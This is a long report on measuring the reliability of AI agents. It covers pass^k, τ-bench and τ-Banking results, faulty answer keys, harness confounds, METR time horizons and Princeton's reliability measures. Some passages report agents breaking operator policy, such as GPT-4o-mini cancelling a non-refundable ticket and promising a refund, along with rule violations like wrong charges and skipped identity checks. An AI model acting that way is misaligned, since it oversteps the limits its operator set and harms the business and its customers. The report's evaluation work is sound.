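score = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.10, an agent with a true rate of 0.20 scores 0.27, and one with a true rate of 0.80 scores 0.78. The judge overrates the weak agent by 7 points and underrates the strong one by 2, so the gap shrinks from 60 points to 51. A builder who had people grade a sample of runs could estimate *a* and *b* and correct the scores with *p* = (score − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). This correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for every agent, which they won't be if the judge is biased toward long, confident answers.

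Both the checklist and Steunebrink call for such a comparison with human graders. But Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. The correction matters when most runs have the same result. If people fail 90 of 100 runs and a judge fails all 100, they agree on 90%. A judge that never passes anything would reach that figure without looking at the work. Cohen's kappa, a common corrected measure, is

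κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is also 90%, so κ is 0. (Caban chose the papers to cover particular problems, so the share may not hold for the field as a whole, and some of the benchmarks use a fixed rule and need no such measure.)

Caban also argues that errors multiply across the stages of an evaluation. If tasks, simulated users and grading keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the "valid signal", at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it is best taken as a warning, because there is no common unit for measuring the three percentages and errors at different stages can also cancel out.

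### Do better-built benchmarks predict performance in use?

The strongest evidence for checklists is that they find real faults. On CVE-Bench, security experts confirmed that the repairs removed false passes. One Terminal-Bench task requires agents to write a single file that works as both C and Python. Its pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the repair because the old verifier had been rejecting valid solutions. The pass rate on another task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because its old verifier had accepted bad work.

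These repairs make the grades more accurate, but they don't show that the scores predict how well an agent will do in a company's own systems, with that company's data and staff. Testing that requires comparing the scores with measurements from actual use. Caban cites a review of 84 papers on agent evaluation, of which 83% measured technical performance, 30% included a human-centred assessment, and only 15% combined the two.

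A study by Seshadri and colleagues, which Caban cites, compared simulated customers with real people from four countries on τ-bench's retail tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers also underestimated agents on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones. The checklist's items on task validity cover tools, environments and correct task set-up, so a benchmark could satisfy them all and still have simulated customers who don't behave like real ones.

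Researchers could test a checklist directly by scoring a group of agents on a benchmark before and after its repair, giving the same agents real jobs, and seeing which set of scores was closer to their success rates on those jobs. Comparing scores would be a better test than comparing rankings. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions of Terminal-Bench, individual scores moved by up to 12 points, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, so both would predict the order of agents in use about equally well. A company could also use the comparison of scores with success rates to learn whether an agent that scores 70% can be expected to finish about 70% of similar work.

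## τ-bench: measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

A company can know that an agent completes 70% of its tasks without knowing whether it will handle the same request correctly every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measures this consistency by running each task several times and estimating pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs succeed. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved 61.2% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its chance of solving a retail task in all of eight runs was under 25%.

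### The customer who couldn't cancel

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. In each task, the agent gets a company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations. A language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent never sees. After the conversation, the verifier compares the database with the state a correct agent would have left, so the agent can ask its questions in any order and word them as it likes.

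A single run can mislead, as one airline task shows. A customer asks to cancel a basic economy ticket bought more than 24 hours earlier without insurance, which the airline's policy forbids. OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests on to many AI models, describes two runs of this task by GPT-4o-mini on its *τ²-Bench* results page. In one, the model looked up the reservation, cited the 24-hour rule and refused. In the other, it cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund.

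The verifier also checks for any facts that the agent had to tell the customer. OpenRouter gives the rule as

reward = database match × message match

where each factor is 0 or 1. In another task, GPT-4o-mini correctly downgraded five business-class reservations but told the customer that this saved $14,965, when the right figure was $23,553. It got no credit for the five correct changes.

### Counting groups of runs

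Suppose an agent attempts one task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. To estimate pass^k, consider every possible group of *k* runs. There are C(*n*,*k*) such groups, where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, and C(*c*,*k*) of them contain only successes. The estimates are therefore

pass^k = C(*c*,*k*) / C(*n*,*k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*,*k*) / C(*n*,*k*)

The second formula subtracts from 1 the share of groups that contain only failures, which leaves the chance of at least one success. For a whole benchmark, the tester calculates the measure for each task and averages the results.

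If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs and *k* = 4, there are 70 possible groups of four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.214. Only two runs failed, so every group of four includes a success and pass@4 is 1.

The chance of drawing four successes without replacement is 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5, which again gives 0.214. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives a higher figure, 0.75⁴ = 0.316, because that is the chance when each run goes back into the pool after it is drawn, so the same successful run can count more than once.

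The shortcut would be right if the agent's true success rate were known, but it is too high on average when the rate is estimated from eight runs. An agent with a true rate of 0.75 won't always succeed in six of them. Sometimes it will succeed in all eight and sometimes in only four, and taking the fourth power raises the estimate more for a lucky result than it lowers it for an unlucky one. On average over all possible results, the shortcut gives 0.393, while the counting formula gives the true value, 0.316.

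Applying the shortcut to the mean of a whole benchmark causes the opposite error when some tasks are easier than others. The steady agent from the start of this report always solves the same 70% of tasks, and the erratic one has a 70% chance on every task.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@8 | 0.70 | 0.9999 |
| pass^8 | 0.70 | 0.058 |
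| Success on eight different tasks in a row | 0.058 | 0.058 |

Raising the mean to the eighth power gives 0.058 for both agents, which is right for the erratic agent but far too low for the steady one.

Pass@k is useful when a programmer has an agent write eight patches and keeps one that passes thorough tests. For refunds, where the same request keeps coming back and each answer takes effect at once, pass^k is a better fit. The mean success rate is still needed alongside either measure to estimate how many customers an agent will fail. If requests arrive in the same mix as the tasks, both agents will fail about 30 customers in 100, regardless of their pass^8 scores.

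The table's last row describes a job made up of eight different tasks. Pass^k doesn't suit this use because it measures repeated attempts at the same task. The job can fail at any of the eight, and each new task has a 30% chance of being one that the steady agent can't do.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o scored 35.2% on the original airline tasks, below the 38% scored by the do-nothing agent. That agent behaves the same way every time, so its pass^8 would also be 38%, and high consistency means little if an agent can get it by never acting.

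Current models do much better on the older tests. On OpenRouter's leaderboard for the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, GPT-5.1 had the top score, 80.0%, as of 20 November 2026, and nine other entries were within two points of it. OpenRouter publishes each model's mean score and, for many models, how much the score varies between runs, but not pass^k, so readers can't tell whether the top models fail the same fifth of the tasks every time. Keren and colleagues made the harder τᶜ-Bench partly because the best models had little room left to improve on τ²-Bench.

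Sierra has also made a harder test, τ-Banking, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) introduced in *τ-Knowledge*. It has 97 tasks set at an imaginary bank. The agent has to search 698 documents to find the bank's rules and learn which tools exist. On average, a task depends on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to settle the dispute first, but many agents follow the order in which the customer asks.

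The table gives τ-Banking results from Shi and colleagues and from Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* (2026), an update two months later.

| Agent and date | Mean success rate | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, searching with a command line, March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.2, searching by similarity of meaning, March 2026 | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, given the right documents, March 2026 | 39.7% | 26.8% |
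| GPT-5.5, free to choose how to search, May 2026 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Sierra reports that pass^4, the share of tasks solved in all four runs, more than doubled between March and May, from 9.3% to 20.6%. The 9.3% comes from the March set-up with the best mean. Compared with the best pass^4 in March, 13.4%, the score rose by about half. These percentages match 9, 20 and 13 of the 97 tasks, so the gain is 11 tasks from the first baseline and 7 from the second. GPT-5.5 could also use all the search methods in the May result, while each March result allowed only one.

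The pass^4 scores are low, but far higher than they would be if every task were equally hard. An agent with a 37.4% chance of success on every task would solve a given task in all four attempts only 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 did this on a fifth of the tasks, so it handles some banking requests reliably and fails at others almost every time.

### How many runs are enough

Testers need at least *k* runs per task to estimate pass^k, and more runs make the estimate less noisy. With four runs, the estimate of pass^4 for one task can only be 0 or 1. If the task's true success rate is 0.75, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.47 with four runs and 0.29 with eight. Averaging over many tasks also reduces this noise.

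Extra runs are a poor substitute for extra tasks, however. A ninth run at cancelling the economy ticket says something about that ticket and almost nothing about lost baggage. If a benchmark has *T* tasks and the agent attempts each *n* times, the standard error of its mean, as an estimate for all work of that kind, is

√((*B* + *W*/*n*) / *T*)

Here *B* is the variance between tasks, and *W* is the variance between runs of the same task. For a mean of 70%, the two add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Suppose each is half of the total and the benchmark has 50 tasks. One run per task gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and eight runs per task reduce it to 4.9. More runs cannot bring it below 4.6. Treating the 400 runs as independent would give 2.3 points, which would be right for 400 different tasks attempted once each.

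Showing that an agent almost never fails takes many more runs. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Showing a success rate of at least 99.9% requires a limit of 0.001, or about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the total rises to about 4,700.

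By this standard, an agent that succeeds at a task in all eight of eight runs could still have a failure rate as high as 31%. That limit comes from the exact calculation, because the 3/*n* rule is too rough for so few runs.

The 3,000 runs also have to cover the tasks that the claim is about. For a claim about a single task, they can all be runs of that task. A claim about airline service in general needs close to 3,000 separately chosen requests. Running each of 50 tasks 60 times without a failure would limit the failure rate on each task to about 5%, but the agent might still fail on up to 6% of the kinds of request that the 50 tasks left out.

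Writing 3,000 sound tasks would be more expensive than running them. GPT-5.1's airline runs on OpenRouter averaged $0.39 and 6.2 minutes each, so 3,000 runs would cost about $1,200 and take 310 hours one after another, or much less time in parallel.

The test environment has to be as reliable as the agent is claimed to be. Shi and colleagues had two annotators check 194 traces, two for each banking task, for mistakes by the simulated customer. In four traces, the customer made a mistake that could have caused even a perfect agent to fail, such as inventing identity details. At that rate, about 60 of 3,000 runs would contain such a mistake, so a perfect agent would probably fail some of them. If every such mistake caused a failure and the mistakes occurred at random, a perfect agent's pass^8 would be about 0.85.

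### Wrong answers in the airline tasks

The original airline tasks had much worse problems. According to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a Princeton University leaderboard, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions. A companion page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, covers the other 26 and lists the kinds of fault:

- answer keys with the wrong passenger details or the wrong type of value
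- answer keys that break the airline's own policy, for instance by cancelling a flight that the agent isn't allowed to cancel
- unclear or incomplete instructions
- requests that are impossible because the dates have passed.

The 13 agents listed on each page averaged about 44% on all 50 tasks and 62% on the clean 26. If the two pages cover the same agents and runs, the agents passed only about 25% of their runs on the 24 faulty tasks. The best score was 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the clean one.

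How a faulty task distorts pass^k depends on the fault. If a correct agent can never match the answer key, the task adds zero to both the mean and pass^k. With 24 such tasks out of 50, an agent that always solved the other 26 would score 52% on both measures. An agent with a 90% chance on each sound task would have a mean of 47% and a pass^8 of 22%, when its true pass^8 is 43%. It would also look oddly steady for an agent with such a low mean, because it fails the impossible tasks every time. Those failures would also raise its outcome consistency, a measure in the Princeton reliability profile that counts repeated failure as consistent.

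Unclear instructions lower pass^k more than the mean. Suppose a request has two reasonable interpretations, only one matches the answer key, and the agent is equally likely to pick either. Its mean on that task is 50%, but its pass^8 is 0.4%. Its pass@8 would be 99.6%, which would hide the problem almost completely.

Answer keys that break the policy are even worse, because they reverse what the score means. If the key requires a forbidden cancellation, an agent that refuses every time gets a pass^8 of 0, while one that breaks the rule every time gets 1.

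Leaked answers can inflate pass^k more than the mean. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the worked examples in its harness included tasks from the test. If a leak like this let the erratic agent solve five of 50 tasks every time, its mean would rise only from 70% to 73%, but its pass^8 would rise from 5.8% to 15.2%.

Sierra has since corrected many of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement credits an audit by Amazon and contributions from users, including Anthropic, for the fixes. The grading still has some weaknesses. OpenRouter notes that the benchmark's checker looks for the exact text "23553", so an agent that tells the customer "$23,552.50" fails. Such a check can also make an agent look erratic when only its rounding varies between runs.

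### What the harness and the scoring can hide

Repeated runs are informative only if the model makes the decisions that matter and the verifier checks the work. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found that ComtradeBench met neither condition before they repaired it. In this benchmark, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

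The scores were so close because the harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the records, which left the models almost nothing to do. The scorer checked the format of the records and the agent's account of its work. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two faults separately by running seven models on the duplicates task, five times each in each harness. In the original harness, all seven submitted identical data, so even a correct scorer would have given them the same score. When the models had to do the work themselves, the old scorer still gave 0.523 to Llama 3.3 70B, whose records were all wrong. With both faults fixed, the scores ranged from 0 to 1. That range partly reflects how well each model could write out the whole set of records, which the task now required. Llama,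 for example, could fetch most of the records but failed to submit them properly.

The repaired benchmark also shows how much a reliability ranking depends on the measure. Zhang and colleagues ran each of eight models ten times on each of five tasks. They scored the runs with F1, which falls when records are missing or wrong.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.930 | 0.924 |
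| Mean of the worst fifth of runs | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Worst run | 0.00 | 0.787 |
| Share of runs scoring at least 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

Haiku looks more reliable for avoiding disastrous runs, while GPT-5 looks better for someone who needs nearly complete records. The evidence about disasters is limited, though. GPT-5's worst ten runs averaged 0.72, so at most two of them scored zero. Haiku had no zeros in 50 runs, but by the 3/*n* rule its true rate of zeros could still be as high as 6%. Additional runs can lower a model's worst score but can't raise it, so worst scores are comparable only when every model has had the same number of runs.

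Some failures that look random have a simple cause. GPT-4o's scores on the duplicates task were a mix of zeros and ones, so the researchers ran it 30 more times. It succeeded in 14 runs and failed in 16. GPT-4o misnumbered the pages and asked the data service for page 0, a request it changed at some point in every successful run but in none of the failed ones. These results give a pass^4 of 0.037 and a pass@4 of 0.93, but a developer would learn more from the traces, which show a fault that one line of instructions might fix.

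Zhang and colleagues found no such fault in τ-bench's scorer. They replayed a successful run and got full marks, then changed what the agent wrote to the database and got zero. The choice of harness may still affect scores. Across the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, the same model's score varied by up to 0.267, and the ranking of the models changed. But each score came from one run on each of 15 tasks, so the largest gap is four tasks and could be due to chance.

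### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports its headline measure, the time horizon, at a stated success rate. It records how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that shows how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that rate is 80%.

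The choice of success rate can change which model comes first. These are METR's original estimates for two models from late 2025, both since overtaken by newer ones:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Opus 4.5 had the longer horizon at 50% and the shorter one at 80%, because its success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer. The estimates are rough. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20 hours, and the five-minute difference at 80% is too small to show which model was better.

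An 80% horizon is also an average over different tasks, so it can't replace pass^k. At that task length, an agent might solve four out of five tasks every time and always fail the fifth, or it might have an 80% chance of solving each one.

Many companies would want a higher success rate than 80%. METR's curve is logistic, which means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon, 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon and 99 to 1 at a 99% horizon. Since ln 99 / ln 4 = 3.31, extending the curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives

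99% horizon = 162 × (32 / 162)^3.31 ≈ 0.75 minutes

or about 45 seconds. Nobody should rely on a curve that far from most of the data. Checking it would take hundreds of very short tasks, and fewer than one in 100 could be faulty, since a higher share would keep even a perfect agent below 99%.

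## The Princeton reliability profile: twelve measures on two benchmarks

Pass^k measures how often an agent can repeat a success, but not whether it copes when a customer words the request differently or a database times out, or whether it can tell that it has failed. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University covered all of these in a profile of twelve measures, which they applied to 15 models. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

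The newer models' consistency scores have risen only slightly, but an agent that always fails gets a perfect score on the main consistency measure. If reliability means that a user can count on an agent to complete a task, the newer models are far more reliable than the old ones.

### Lessons from aircraft and reactors

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and cars have long measured more than how well a system performs on average. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed their practices and found four recurring concerns.

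- **Consistency.** The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires flight-critical software to do the same thing every time in the same conditions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets response times for reactor computers.
- **Robustness.** The FAA requires tests of aircraft sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. In the car industry, NASA's investigation of unintended acceleration in Toyotas looked for failures outside normal conditions.
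- **Predictability.** Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail, so that fewer failures come as a surprise.
- **Safety.** The FAA's target is at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a much stricter limit than for minor faults.

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't use that definition because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure for an agent, what requests it should expect or what conditions it has to work in. For example, people may disagree about whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. They offer their measures as a practical start until the field settles these questions. A reliability score of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that an agent works 85% of the time, and it isn't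 comparable with the FAA's target.

### The measures

Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs at a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
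| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and the number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Fault | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How much survives when data formats and tool settings change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much survives when the instructions are worded differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether runs with, say, 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
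| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close each confidence rating is to the result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of runs that break no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs at a task,

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

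averaged over all tasks. It is 1 if the runs all have the same result and 0 if they split evenly. The measures of action mix and order compare only successful runs, according to Princeton's *Methodology* page. Action order depends on how many actions someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's list into another's.

Each robustness measure is a ratio, with a maximum of 1:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / normal accuracy

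For predictability, let *c* be the agent's confidence and *y* its result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The paper turns the usual Brier score upside down so that higher is better:

Brier score = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

An agent that is 90% confident and fails gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for that run. If it succeeds, it gets 0.99.

Safety combines how often an agent breaks the rules with how serious the violations are:

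safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

Higher scores are better, so a low harm-severity score means serious harm. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, and its violations had an average weight of 0.70, so its safety score is 1 − 0.64 × 0.70 = 0.55.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety. Consistency weights outcomes, actions and resources equally, robustness is the average of its three ratios, and predictability uses only the Brier score.

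### How the experiments worked

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code to find a short answer. From τ-bench, they used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors. On each benchmark, they ran every model in the same harness, five times per task.

For prompt robustness, GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. It was supposed to keep the meaning, but one of the paper's own examples gives away two steps of the reasoning. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks about Paris. The paper describes no check of meaning beyond cleaning up the text and dropping very short versions,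 so some of the differences in accuracy may come from changes in the tasks' meaning.

The environment test changed formats without changing the facts. A flight's departure time might change from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and `flight_number` might become `flightNumber`.

For the fault test, software disrupted 20% of tool calls, mostly with timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors. In the code printed in the paper, the harness retries a disrupted call up to three times before the agent gets an error. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so all three fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. The agent therefore gets an error on about 2% of all calls, and a run with ten calls would have no errors about four times in five.

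After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-ratings because people who use commercial models usually can't see the models' internal probabilities. The researchers also used GPT-4o to check the traces for rule violations, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

### An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent

An agent with a 70% chance of success on every run has a true outcome consistency of (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16, but the estimate from five runs averages 0.33, about twice that. All five runs have the same result 17% of the time, which scores 1. They split four to one 39% of the time, which scores 0.36, and three to two 44% of the time, which scores 0.04.

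In general, with *K* runs per task,

average score = true value + (1 − true value) / *K*

The first version of the paper had a different problem. Its formula gave 0 to any task whose runs didn't all succeed or all fail, so four successes in five runs scored the same as three. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, the new formula is meant to describe the runs that took place, not to estimate the results of other runs. That is reasonable for a record of an experiment, but a company choosing an agent wants to know about future runs.

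In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose a measure without this bias. It averages agreement over every pair of runs, then rescales the result so that 50% agreement gives 0 and full agreement gives 1. Two runs by the 70% agent agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so its score is 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16. The measure works with two or more runs, though the estimate is noisy when there are few.

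The τ-bench scores now on the dashboard fit three runs per task, not the five given in the paper. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), and no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) gives that figure. In March 2026, most of the scores on the τ-bench *Benchmark* page fitted five runs. With three runs, the 70% agent's outcome consistency would average 0.44 instead of 0.33, so this measure could rise between versions of the dashboard even if the agents didn't change.

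Three runs also make it possible to break down a score. Princeton has a page for each model, including *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last three columns of this table are calculated from the accuracy and consistency figures on those pages.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks always solved | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks always failed |
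|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |

The three consistency scores are close, but GPT-5.5 gets most of its score from tasks it always solves, while Claude 3 Haiku gets most of its score from tasks it always fails. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, though their accuracies are 12.9% and 79.2%, respectively.

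Rabanser and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure how much an agent's results vary separately from how good they are, and failures that recur on the same tasks are easier to plan for. But consistency still depends partly on accuracy. An agent with a 12.9% chance of answering each GAIA question correctly would have a true consistency of 0.55, and one with a 79.2% chance would have 0.34. A weak agent therefore gets a fairly high score even if its few successes are luck.

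Outcome consistency is meaningful only alongside accuracy, because it can fall as an agent improves. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, though most users would prefer the agent with the higher success rate.

### Results by dimension

The dashboard still had the same 15 agents in late November 2026. The final paper had added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to the models in the first version, but Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The newest model in the set is from May 2026. These are the averages over both benchmarks for seven of the models:

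| Model and release date | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 62.2% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
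| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 79.1% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Consistency has changed the least. The paper reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Another possible explanation is that the measure counts repeated failure as consistency, which raises the scores of small models that regularly fail hard tasks.

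Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents choose similar actions from run to run but take them in different orders. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the consistency of its mix of actions and 0.53 for the consistency of their order. Some gap is expected because runs with the same mix can still differ in order, whereas runs with the same order must have the same mix. They interpret the gap as a sign of weak planning, but this doesn't follow if the order made no difference to the task.

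On robustness, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when faults occurred, according to the GAIA *Benchmark* page. GPT-5.2 kept 62%. Changes to data formats also had little effect. Few errors reached the agents, so the fault scores are weak evidence of how they would perform in a serious outage.

Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more. On GAIA, models kept 66% to 100% of their accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 86%, which would lower its accuracy from 76.2% to about 66%. GPT-5.5 kept 91% on GAIA and 100% on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misunderstanding does more damage on GAIA because it can lead the agent to run a completely different web search, while the airline agent on τ-bench has only a few possible actions.

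Calibration has improved, especially in Claude models, but agents are still poor at picking out their own failures. Discrimination measures this ability as an AUC, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.57 and Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.73. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 also scored 0.57, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. The paper reports that for most models, handing the least confident τ-bench cases to a person would be hardly better than handing over random cases.

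Faulty tasks make predictability look worse, because an agent that is rightly confident appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictability is 0.56 on all 50 airline tasks and 0.78 on the 26 sound ones.

The newer models also break fewer rules, and the most common violation is still a wrong charge or refund. Small differences between models mean little, though. For example, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about five of its 78 τ-bench runs, and GPT-5.2 did so in about four.

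### Has reliability lagged behind accuracy?

Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose by 63 percentage points and overall reliability by 0.16. These gains are hard to compare directly because they are on different scales. Claude 3 Haiku's reliability was already 0.69, only 0.31 below a perfect score. Gemini 3.5 Flash closed about half of that gap, and about three-quarters of the corresponding gap in accuracy. By this comparison, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw figures.

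Ceiling effects account for part of the lag. Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.92 for robustness, so no later model could gain more than 0.08. A harder fault test might have shown more progress, or it might have shown that the newer models are no better.

Most of the rise in the overall score came from predictability, which contributed 0.13 of the 0.16. But the Brier score depends heavily on accuracy. An agent that reported 90% confidence after every run would score 0.32 with Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.83 with Gemini 3.5 Flash's, even though its confidence would not distinguish successful runs from failed ones. The actual scores were 0.43 and 0.81. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on τ-bench, and would have scored 0.837 by reporting 79.5% confidence every time. The gains in overall reliability therefore partly reflect gains in accuracy.

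The evidence for a lag is strongest for consistency. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was 0.60, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.2. Users would notice this, because an agent that solves more tasks but varies just as much will succeed only sometimes on many of the new ones.

However, the number of tasks that models solve every time has grown a lot. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in every run on at most three of the 26 airline tasks, while GPT-5.5 did so on at least 18. Anyone who needs those tasks done correctly every time would call that a large improvement in reliability. The paper's conclusion holds for variation in agents' results and for their ability to recognize failures on GAIA, but it would mislead a reader who takes "reliable" to mean "dependably successful".

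The experiments also cover a narrow range of work. Airline service tasks and research questions can't represent coding or long office tasks, and 26 tasks are few even for airline work. Results from a single harness may not hold in another. A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new papers, points out that companies make agents reliable mainly through retries, fallbacks and human checks, which are part of the harness.

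The temperature setting also differed between models. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where possible, which removes one source of variation and may make agents look steadier than they would be in use. Six of the 15 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They don't offer this setting, so they ran with their providers' defaults. Any comparison between the two groups includes this difference in settings.

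### Will better models solve the problem anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections to measuring reliability separately from accuracy. One is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent and could safely claim complete confidence, but current agents are far from that. Below 100%, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. On GAIA, two models with about 26% accuracy have overall reliability scores of 0.76 and 0.82, a gap that exists mostly because one rates its confidence better.

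In *New Paper*, an essay on the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think that for high-stakes work without supervision, reliability stops being a separate concern somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they reject that forecast because they expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Their expectation is plausible, but two years of results can't confirm it.

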